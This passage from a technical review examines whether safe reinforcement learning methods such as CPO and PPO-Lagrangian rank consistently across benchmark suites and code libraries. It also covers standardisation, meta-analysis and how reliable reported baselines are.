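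The amount of data per update may also matter. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, between updates. The 2017 experiments used about 50 episodes per update for the humanoid, 200 for the ant on Circle and more than 3,000 for the point robot on Gather. Safety Gym also changes the layout every episode, so costs vary more. I conjecture that noisy cost estimates harm CPO more than a Lagrangian method, because CPO computes its penalty from the latest batch alone, while a Lagrangian multiplier accumulates over many batches. Neither study tested this.

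CPO's performance also depends on its settings. For the ant and humanoid, Achiam had to set one parameter below 1 so that the cost estimates relied less on long stretches of experience. At 1, CPO overestimated how much its updates would affect cost and took unsafe steps. A value of 0.5 worked best, and 0.92 worked nearly as well.

Ji and colleagues compared three code libraries, which helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the code. The table averages their results for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian over four navigation tasks (Goal and Button, each with Point and Car) and six speed-limit tasks. Returns are fractions of unconstrained PPO's return, and the costs in brackets are multiples of the cost limit.

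| Library | Navigation, CPO | Navigation, TRPO-Lagrangian | Speed limits, CPO | Speed limits, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.44 (1.52) | 0.44 (1.09) | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.57 (0.98) |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.70 (2.79) | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.31 (1.02) | 0.32 (0.84) |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18 (2.46) | 0.26 (0.78) | 0.30 (0.84) | 0.46 (0.85) |

On navigation, CPO has the higher cost in all three libraries, so a mistake in OpenAI's code probably doesn't fully explain the gap, though the code does affect its size. With OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, CPO has a much higher return and three times the cost, similar to the results in the Safety Gym paper. With SafePO, the returns are equal and the costs are closer. On the speed-limit tasks, the comparison of which method is safer comes out differently in each library.

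The reversal therefore seems to come partly from the kind of task. Results on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks, which resemble the 2017 tasks, are consistent with this: CPO's cost averaged 1.59 times the limit over five robots, slightly less than TRPO-Lagrangian's 1.74. But PPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 1.33 times the limit, so even on Circle CPO did not regain its lead over Lagrangian methods in general.

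### The same nine tasks in two suites

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium share nine first-level tasks, which pair Goal, Button and Push with the Point, Car and Doggo robots. Both papers test CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on them. The order by return is the same in both suites, with CPO first and PPO-Lagrangian last, so τ is 1. Without the Point robot's Push task, though, TRPO-Lagrangian overtakes CPO in Safety-Gymnasium.

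Violations agree less well. The next table applies Safety Gym's formula to the average results in Safety-Gymnasium.

| Method | Normalised violation, Safety Gym | Normalised violation, Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.034 | 0.095 |
| CPO | 0.757 | 0.084 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian swap places, which gives a τ of 0.33. Ray and colleagues applied the formula to each run rather than to averages, which tends to give higher values, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold drop in CPO's violation. The two sets of results also differ in their code, tuning and models of the Point and Car robots. The library comparison above suggests that the code accounts for much of the difference.

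### Navigation and speed limits

Ji and colleagues' main experiment varies the task but uses the same code library, SafePO, throughout. They trained eight constrained methods on 20 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks. Three of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. RCPO is another multiplier method. PCPO first takes a step that raises reward, then moves the policy back towards policies that meet the limit. CUP does something similar with simpler calculations.

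| Method | Mean return, navigation (rank) | Mean return, speed limits (rank) | Navigation tasks within limit, of 20 | Speed-limit tasks within limit, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 0.784 (1) | 0.528 (7) | 7 | 6 |
| CPO | 0.673 (2) | 0.543 (6) | 8 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.644 (3) | 0.573 (2) | 8 | 4 |
| CUP | 0.410 (4) | 0.565 (3) | 11 | 6 |
| PCPO | 0.404 (5) | 0.448 (8) | 9 | 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.356 (6) | 0.548 (5) | 14 | 5 |
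| FOCOPS | 0.352 (7) | 0.552 (4) | 7 | 5 |
| PID multiplier | 0.302 (8) | 0.605 (1) | 9 | 6 |

Of the 28 pairs formed by the eight methods, nine have the same order by return in both suites and 19 have the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 19)/28, or −0.36. This is evidence against strong positive transfer. It does not show that the order truly reverses, because unrelated rankings would produce a value at least this far from zero about 28 per cent of the time.

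An outlying return of 5.30 on Push with the Point robot raises RCPO's average. Removing that task changes the top of the navigation ranking but leaves τ at −0.36. Removing the PID version, which ranks last on navigation and first on speed limits, has a larger effect, bringing τ to −0.14. On the speed-limit tasks, six of the eight methods are within 0.05 of each other, and Ji and colleagues call the differences there negligible.

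The next table splits the navigation tasks by job. Each value compares the eight methods' rankings by return on two kinds of task.

| τ | Push | Button | Circle | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Push | | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.29 |
| Button | | | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Circle | | | | 0.21 |

The rankings on Goal and Push agree most closely (0.64), probably because a robot has to steer around the same kind of hazard in both. On its own, that value would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but chance alone would produce at least one value this strong in ten comparisons about a quarter of the time. All six values within navigation are positive, but most are small.

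These figures don't account for cost, and many of the returns came from policies that broke the cost limit. If the winner is the method with the highest return within the limit, RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each win four of the 20 navigation tasks. No method meets the limit on Button with the racing car. The PID version wins or ties on four of the six speed-limit tasks but wins only two navigation tasks. On one of those, Button with the Point robot, it wins with a return of zero because every other method exceeds the limit.

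### Six benchmarks with shared code

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) comes closer to changing only the suite. It uses the SafeRL-Kit library to run five safe methods on six tasks, some of them based on Safety Gym, safe-control-gym and MetaDrive. Every method builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and aims for zero cost. All tasks use the same safety threshold and assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to every other step. Each result is an average over five seeds.

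The methods differ in how they keep the agent safe. Safety Layer replaces a risky action with the nearest one that a simple model predicts to be safe. Recovery RL switches to a second policy when the risk looks high. The Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for all states, while feasible actor-critic (FAC) trains a network to choose a multiplier for each state. Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), the researchers' own method, trains the policy with a fixed penalty and then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps.

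The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps in each method's final test episodes.

| Task | USL | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 0.63 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.00 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Drone following a path | 0.17 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 |
| Point robot reaching a goal | 1.49 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.84 |
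| Arm pushing a cube | 0.17 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 |
| Driving in traffic | 0.85 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 |

The average τ across the 15 pairs of the six tasks is 0.46. Much of this agreement comes from USL, which is safest on five tasks and second safest on the other. Without USL, the average is 0.21. Among the remaining four methods, the rankings differ most between the ant and drone tasks, with a τ of −0.67. The rankings on the cart and the point robot are identical, but FAC and the Lagrangian method differ by only 0.01 percentage points on the cart, which is well within the noise.

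Rankings by return do not agree, with an average τ of −0.10, and a different method comes first on nearly every task. USL has the highest return on the drone and arm tasks but the lowest on the point robot's task. Its low cost there came with a much lower return than Safety Layer's (6.4 against 13.6).

The published numbers may contain errors. Safety Layer and the Lagrangian method have identical results on the arm task, 6.28 with an interval of ±4.44. On the drone task, unconstrained TD3 is unsafe on 48.4 per cent of steps in one table and exactly half that, 24.2 per cent, in another. The TD3 discrepancy does not affect the ranking of the safe methods, but the identical arm results could.

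### The same methods in GUARD

Zhao and colleagues also tested Safety Layer, USL, FAC and a Lagrangian method on GUARD's tasks, alongside CPO, PCPO and an interior-point method. They too aimed for zero cost and used one library, but they built every method on TRPO.

At least two of Zhang and colleagues' findings did not carry over to GUARD. FAC was safer than the Lagrangian method on five of their six tasks, but in GUARD it earned more reward and was slightly less safe on every kind of task except Defense. USL, the safest method in SafeRL-Kit, learned only "mediocre safe policies" in GUARD and had particular trouble with Chase, where the robot follows moving targets.

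The suite is only one possible reason. USL relies on a network that predicts future cost, and TD3 can train this network on old experience, whereas TRPO uses only fresh experience. Zhao and colleagues also gave USL and Safety Layer a warm-up in which the agent ignored cost for the first third of training. USL's inventors, who knew best how to tune it, were also no longer the ones running it.

Within GUARD, the ranking depends on the robot. Lagrangian methods were the safest on legged robots but had mediocre returns, and they struggled to earn reward with robotic arms. USL and Safety Layer did well on both reward and safety with the arms but failed to keep the ant safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cost is harder to predict for a robot with many joints, so methods that correct individual actions make more mistakes.

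The overall ranking in the GUARD paper is less clear. Early on, the paper states that USL and Safety Layer reduce cost better than the CPO-type and Lagrangian methods. Later, based on average scores in four test settings, it ranks USL and Safety Layer last for safety and Lagrangian methods first. The later claim is easier to check against the paper's other comparisons, and it fits the ant results.

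In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed only the hazards, replacing eight fixed ones with eight "ghosts" that drift towards the Point robot. With these harder hazards, the safety gap between the Lagrangian and interior-point methods widened. The researchers also report that most methods became safer, but they measured cost relative to unconstrained TRPO, whose own cost rose. If TRPO's cost went from 10 to 40 and a safe method's from 5 to 10, the safe method's relative cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 even though its actual cost had doubled.

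### Driving and walking in CRAX

P3O won the most of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and level (eight), followed by FOCOPS (six), but they won mostly on different kinds of task. FOCOPS won five of the nine combinations that involve driving the Point robot (Goal, Push and Circle) and none of the 12 that involve walking (Velocity, Height, Lift and Pathway). P3O won one driving combination and seven walking ones.

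The next table ranks five constrained methods by return in every combination and averages the ranks. A lower number is better.

| Method | Mean rank, driving | Mean rank, walking |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| P3O | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRPO | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| PID multiplier | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Three pairs of methods rank in the same order on both suites, six rank in opposite orders and one is tied, so Kendall's τ is −0.3. FOCOPS causes most of the disagreement, and without it τ is 0.17. Five methods are too few for either value to be statistically significant, but FOCOPS's results differ between the suites by far more than the noise. On the first level of Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS had a return of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

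On the humanoid task, FOCOPS earned 4 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return in CRAX but 71 per cent in Safety-Gymnasium, almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian's 72 per cent there, so the CRAX result doesn't show that FOCOPS is bad at walking tasks in general. Tomilin and colleagues varied FOCOPS's settings only on Point Goal, Point Push and the arm's Reach task, so its settings may not suit walking robots. Its lead in driving is also uncertain, because changing one of PPO's general settings removed that lead on Goal and Push.

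FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version appear in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, so we can compare their rankings on the three first-level Point tasks that the suites share by name.

| Task | Order by return, both suites | Best return within limit, Safety-Gymnasium | Best return within limit, CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian, PID | none | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Push | FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian, PID | PID | FOCOPS |
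| Circle | PID, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |

The three methods rank in the same order by return in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX on all three tasks, even though the robot, arena, physics engine, code and training length all differ. When methods must also stay within the safety limit, the winner differs between the suites on every task. On Push, for example, FOCOPS earned the highest return in both suites, but it stayed within the limit in CRAX and exceeded it by 151 per cent in Safety-Gymnasium. Some of the agreement on return may be luck, because the three methods' returns on Circle in CRAX were within 2 per cent of each other.

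Even within one suite, changing the base algorithm can produce mixed results across tasks. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with its off-policy counterpart, SAC-Lagrangian, on four CRAX tasks. SAC-Lagrangian had a much higher return on Humanoid Height (4,988 against 2,719) and a slightly higher one on Reach. PPO-Lagrangian led on Point Goal and the ant's Velocity task.

When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings with camera images, no method, not even unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight CRAX tasks. Algorithm rankings based on sensor readings may therefore be a poor guide to rankings on HASARD, the video-game suite, where the agent sees only images.

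### Rankings on recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning removes exploration as a source of variation, because methods learn from recorded episodes. The DSRL benchmark (Liu et al.) has 38 datasets from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. It applies one protocol to all of them, so results can be compared across suites without changing the scoring rule.

DSRL normalises cost by dividing it by the cost limit, as Safety-Gymnasium's developers do. The same excess therefore produces a higher normalised cost under a tighter limit. A policy that goes 5 units over has a normalised cost of 1.5 if the limit is 10 and 1.06 if the limit is 80. As with raw costs, a low cost on one task can mask a violation on another when costs are averaged across a suite.

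Algorithms could also rank differently on two of DSRL's suites because the recorded data differ. A method that imitates good episodes will do well where the data contain many safe, high-reward episodes, whatever the physics engine or type of hazard.

### Findings that do recur

Unconstrained agents were unsafe in almost every setting tested. PPO exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks in Ji and colleagues' results and in 21 of the 24 combinations in CRAX. In SafeRL-Kit, unconstrained TD3 had the highest share of unsafe steps on all six tasks.

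Constraints also usually reduce return. All 48 constrained results on Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks were below PPO's return, as were 141 of the 160 on navigation tasks. The 19 exceptions all come from five tasks that PPO had probably not learned well. SafeRL-Kit has one clear exception, a task in which an arm pushes a cube. TD3's return there was 0.16, while the safe methods' returns were between 0.55 and 0.96. Collisions with a second cube may have kept TD3 from finishing the task, in which case safety and reward did not conflict.

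CPO tends to have higher costs than Lagrangian methods on navigation tasks. This happened with all three robots in Safety Gym, in all three code libraries where Ji and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian, and in Zhao and colleagues' averages for GUARD. SafeOR-Gym adds little evidence either way, because CPO met the cost limit on only one task fewer than TRPO-Lagrangian. The pattern did not hold on speed-limit tasks with SafePO, where CPO met the cost limit on all six and TRPO-Lagrangian on only four.

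## What have standardisation and pooled evidence shown?

Shared tasks and code have made the standard safe RL methods much easier to run, but the same method still gets very different scores in different papers. On the first level of Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's return ranges from 10.2 to 23.5 across five sources. A brief search found no meta-analysis of safe RL results.

### What can be standardised

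Researchers can standardise the interface, tasks, algorithm code and protocol, and can agree to release raw results. A common interface lets any method run on any suite that reports cost separately from reward. Common tasks use the same robot, hazards and cost function, and common code removes differences between implementations of the same method. The protocol covers the remaining choices, such as the cost limit, training length, number of seeds and scoring rule. If researchers also release the return and cost of every run, others can apply a different scoring rule without retraining.

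### OmniSafe and SafePO

OpenAI released code for four methods alongside Safety Gym in 2019. Ji and colleagues report that OpenAI never updated the code and that it depends on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. They built OmniSafe at Peking University to replace such scattered code. It includes 33 safe methods, counting variants. Most learn from fresh experience, as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO do, but others learn from stored experience, from recorded datasets or with a learned model of the task.

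OmniSafe separates the learning algorithm from the form of the safety problem. An adapter sits between them and prepares the data. To turn PPO into Sauté, for example, a user swaps in a different adapter and leaves PPO unchanged. Two methods that share most of their code are easier to compare because they have fewer accidental differences.

SafePO, which comes from the same group, is a library built mainly for benchmarking, and a single command runs its whole benchmark. Its documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* lists the settings for PPO-Lagrangian, including these:

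| Setting | SafePO's value |
|---|---|
| Cost limit | 25 |
| Multiplier at the start | 0.001 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.035 |
| Training length | 10 million steps; 100 million for Doggo |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| PPO clip | 0.2 |
| Units per network layer | 64; 256 for Doggo and the ant |

Some of the choices in the code are not part of the usual description of the method. SafePO combines reward and cost as

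$$A=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ estimate how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average action. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops a large multiplier from making the policy updates too big. At λ = 0.001, cost has almost no influence, and at λ = 1 it has the same weight as reward.

SafePO updates the multiplier, λ, once per epoch with the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the error, so during a steady violation λ rises by about 0.035 per epoch whether the cost is 30 or 300. Under the textbook rule, λ would rise 55 times as fast at a cost of 300 as at a cost of 30. With SafePO's settings, λ takes about 29 epochs of steady violation to rise from 0.001 to 1.

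SafePO's developers also found that normalising observations consistently improved results, but normalising rewards sometimes made them worse, especially for the hopper and walker. A group that wrote its own implementation could easily choose differently on all these points and still call it PPO-Lagrangian.

OmniSafe's published benchmark also uses a limit of 25 and runs for 10 million steps, and its example script uses five seeds. OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* recommends running the benchmark on CPUs rather than GPUs because the developers produced their own results that way.

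Both libraries' results show CPO's tendency to exceed the cost limit, one of the more robust findings in the field. SafePO's overview describes CPO as steadier than PPO-Lagrangian but more prone to break the limit. In OmniSafe, CPO's cost averages 40.1 over eight navigation tasks, against 32.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 28.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO exceeded the limit on all eight of these tasks but met it on all six speed-limit tasks. The violations match the pattern in Safety Gym, though OmniSafe and SafePO share developers and so are not fully independent checks.

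### How OmniSafe compares with other libraries

Ji and colleagues compared OmniSafe with Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement learning libraries. They tested only unconstrained methods, on six speed-limit tasks, and measured only return. The table shows the results for PPO after 1 million steps.

| Robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
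| Half-cheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Walker | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |

OmniSafe had the highest PPO return on four of the six tasks, and Stable-Baselines3 had the highest TRPO return on four. The gap between libraries depends heavily on the method and the robot. The best library's PPO return was 15 per cent above the worst library's on the walker but seven times the worst on the swimmer. The SAC returns of OmniSafe and Tianshou were within about 11 per cent of each other on every task.

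Tuning may account for some of these gaps, since Stable-Baselines3 used different settings for each task and OmniSafe used one set throughout. The comparison is good evidence that OmniSafe's basic algorithms learn competently, but much weaker evidence about its safe methods, because the algorithms compared don't use a multiplier or an estimate of future cost.

Ji and colleagues write that they also checked the safe methods against the original papers, but their results for P3O are hard to reconcile with that. On all eight navigation tasks, P3O exceeded the cost limit and achieved almost nothing, with returns between −2.1 and 1.6. It did much better in its inventors' own tests and in CRAX. The cause may be unsuitable settings or harder tasks rather than a programming error.

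### The search for a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate and measures how much the studies disagree. *Distilling Information from a Flood* (2018) described the practice as not yet established in machine learning and proposed experimenting with it there, while acknowledging that it might have drawbacks.

The closest work in safe RL does not pool existing results. Wachi and colleagues' survey compares definitions of safety, not scores. Spoor and colleagues re-ran Lagrangian methods at several cost limits, and Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of seeds, but both studies produced new results. SafeRL-Kit and DSRL each apply one protocol to several suites, which avoids many of the problems of pooling but does not use results already published.

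A meta-analysis of safe RL should pool the difference between two methods within each paper, because both methods then usually share the same code, tasks and scoring rule. If $\Delta_i$ is that difference in paper $i$, a standard estimate of the average difference is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2+b^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard error of $\Delta_i$ and $b$ is the spread of the true differences between papers. Precise results get more weight, but if $b$ is large, every paper counts almost equally and the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

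$s_i$ is often hard to calculate from published tables because the number after the ± sign means different things in different papers. It is a standard deviation in OmniSafe's tables and a 95 per cent confidence interval in Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon's *CSPO* (2026). Liu and colleagues calculate a standard deviation over 500 test episodes from five trained agents, which mixes variation between episodes with variation between agents.

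Selective reporting would be another problem. Most papers introduce a method, and researchers have a reason to show their own method winning, so pooling the headline comparisons would exaggerate the gains. Comparisons between two older methods should be less biased, because the researchers usually have no stake in which one does better.

### One baseline in five sources

The next table, compiled for this reference, collects PPO-Lagrangian results on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal task from five sources, which are not a random sample. Dashes mark missing details. Belouadah and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not name the level beside their results, but their returns fit the first level much better than the second, where OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian had a return of only 2.0.

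| Source | Return | Cost | Limit | Steps | Seeds | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 13.0 | 25.8 | 25 | 10 million | 5 in the script | OmniSafe |
| Belouadah and colleagues, 2026 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 25 | 10 million | 5 | OmniSafe |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 23.5 | 20.7 | 20 | – | 5 | Adapted from RLSF |
| Spoor and colleagues, 2025 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 25 | – | – | – |
| Tetteh and Fleming, 2026 | 10.2 | 55 | 25 | – | Mostly 3 | – |

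The highest return is more than twice the lowest, and the standard deviation across the five sources is 6.2. Differences in the cost limit do not explain the spread, since the highest return came with the strictest limit. Safety also varies. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was clearly within the limit in Belouadah and colleagues' results but more than double the limit in Tetteh and Fleming's. The Safety-Gymnasium paper falls in between, with a cost of about 37.5 using SafePO.

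The gap between the first two rows is surprising because both use the same library, limit and training length. Chance may explain much of it. If OmniSafe's standard deviation of 6.95 came entirely from differences between five seeds, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 8.6, almost as large as the gap of 8.8. Another possible reason is that Belouadah and colleagues use interquartile means over the last fifth of training, while OmniSafe's developers tested policies after training ended. A single test of a method whose cost oscillates is likely to be noisier than an average over many epochs.

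The same two sources agree much better on four other methods. The table gives returns on the same task at a limit of 25, with costs in brackets.

| Method | OmniSafe | Belouadah and colleagues | A source outside this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20.5 (28.8) | 22.6 (26.9) | 2.9 (19), Tetteh and Fleming |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 (33.7) | 15.6 (30.8) | 25.4 (52), Tetteh and Fleming |
| PID multiplier | 8.4 (25.7) | 6.4 (25.1) | 24.7 (30.8), Spoor and colleagues |
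| PCPO | 18.6 (23.0) | 19.8 (27.1) | – |

The two OmniSafe-based sources differ by no more than about 2 on every row, whereas the outside results differ from them by roughly 10 to 20. Sharing a library seems to make scores much more repeatable, probably because the default settings are shared as well as the code. The OmniSafe scores are not necessarily the right ones, though. The PID version's return of 24.7 elsewhere suggests that OmniSafe's default settings may lower that method's return on this task.

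The sources still disagree when the two methods are compared within each one. CPO's return was 7.5 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's in OmniSafe's results, 0.8 higher in Belouadah and colleagues', and 7.3 lower in Tetteh and Fleming's. The simple average of these differences is 0.3, but reporting that the methods are about equal would hide the large lead each had in one source.

### Baselines and claimed gains

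Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction is stronger where changes to the policy have less effect on cost. On Point Goal, CSPO's return was 23.8, 2.0 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. The spread of PPO-Lagrangian's return across the five sources is 13.3, more than six times that gain.

This means that comparing a new method with a number copied from another paper could not establish a gain of 2.0. It does not refute CSPO's gain, because CSPO and its baseline ran under the same conditions, but the paper's evidence for this one task is thin, since the margin of error for the difference is about 2.5. CSPO's higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on eight of nine tasks is better support.

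Other papers' results can also reveal a weak baseline. CSPO's largest relative gain over PPO-Lagrangian was on the hopper's Velocity task, where its return was 1,692 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 607. At the same limit, Spoor and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian reached 1,683, possibly because they trained it for longer, since their runs with fixed multipliers lasted 35 million steps. CSPO still used less of its cost budget (7.1 compared with 24.5), but most of its apparent advantage in return could come from a baseline that had not learned the task well.

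A similar check changes what a comparison by Liu and colleagues shows. On Point Goal, their SAC-SGPC scored 25.6 and CPO scored 7.1 after 3 million steps. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, CPO reached 22.6 after 10 million steps, though its cost was slightly over the limit. Liu and colleagues note that methods like CPO may need more experience. Their result is therefore good evidence that SAC-SGPC learns faster, but most of the 18.5-point gap would probably disappear with longer training.

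Li and colleagues' paper differs in using PPO-Lagrangian, which receives the true cost, as a target rather than a competing method. On Goal, their method's return was 23.4, close to PPO-Lagrangian's 23.5. An underperforming PPO-Lagrangian would have made the target easier to reach, but theirs has the highest return in the table.

### One suite or several?

The best argument for a single standard suite is that researchers could stop retraining old methods. Belouadah and colleagues compare 12 methods on nine tasks with five seeds, for a total of 540 training runs, only 45 of which train CSPO. If reliable results for the other 11 methods already existed under the same conditions, the researchers could use the saved computing time for more seeds or harder tasks.

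A common suite would also make mistakes easier to notice, because many groups would run the same baseline and could compare their scores. Ji and colleagues argue that the lack of a unified framework has slowed the field. They have an interest in saying so, but groups did rely on OpenAI's unmaintained code for years, which supports their claim.

The main danger is that methods become fitted to the suite. Supervised learning normally holds out some data for a final test, but most safe RL papers tune and report on the same tasks. For example, Belouadah and colleagues studied CSPO's main setting on Point Goal, one of the tasks in their final results. They set it to 0.3 for all navigation tasks and 0.85 for all speed-limit tasks. This is far less tuning than choosing a value for each task, but it leaves open how well either value would work on a new kind of task. If every group used the same suite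 for years, this fitting could build up across papers even if each group tuned only lightly.

Defects would spread too. Every paper that uses OmniSafe's P3O with unsuitable settings has a weak baseline, and agreement between such papers would make P3O's poor results look well established. The risk is greater because Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe all come from the same group. A second suite from another group is more likely to expose an error than another experiment with the same code.

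A single suite would narrow the range of problems researchers study. SafeOR-Gym is a better compromise because it adds industrial tasks on which OmniSafe's existing methods can run. A common interface seems a better candidate for a universal standard than any one suite, because it saves much of the programming work without requiring everyone to study the same tasks.

### What researchers have adopted

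Recent papers suggest that the interface and tasks have become established. Belouadah, Li, Liu and their respective colleagues all use Safety-Gymnasium, as does *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the multiplier by estimating disturbances in the cost. All four papers use five seeds, which has become a convention, although the CRAX seed study suggests that five is too few to confirm small gains.

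Only some research groups use shared code. Belouadah's and Zhang's groups use OmniSafe, and Wagner and colleagues took their baselines from SafePO, while Li and colleagues adapted code from an earlier paper on learning from preferences. Many studies set the cost limit at 25, but many others do not.

Scoring has hardly been standardised, even among users of the same library. Belouadah and colleagues introduce three measures of how an agent recovers from violations: the share of training epochs over the limit, excluding the first 30 per cent of training; the number of epochs until the cost returns below the limit; and how much return the agent keeps in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues also report how often the cost exceeds the limit during training, but they combine it with the average size of the violation and the average cost, so the two papers' figures cannot be compared directly.

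The lack of a protocol also lets researchers choose flattering results for their summaries. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract reductions of up to 74 per cent in the violation rate, 89 per cent in the size of violations and 67 per cent in average cost. All three figures match a single row of a sensitivity test on a racing car task. That row uses the best of three values for one setting, with the PID multiplier as the baseline. In the main comparison of the same two PPO-based methods on that task, the reductions were smaller but still substantial, at 35, 55 and 39 per cent.

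Releasing raw results is the least developed part of standardisation. OmniSafe's documentation offers raw data and training logs, which is more than most papers provide. Records also need version numbers, because OmniSafe's published averages can differ between its paper and its documentation. For the TRPO version of Sauté on the Car robot's Goal task, the paper lists a return of 1.9 and a cost of 4.9, while the documentation lists 16.7 and 23.6. Without the individual runs and the exact code behind each number, a reader cannot tell whether the developers fixed an error, changed a setting or tested different agents.
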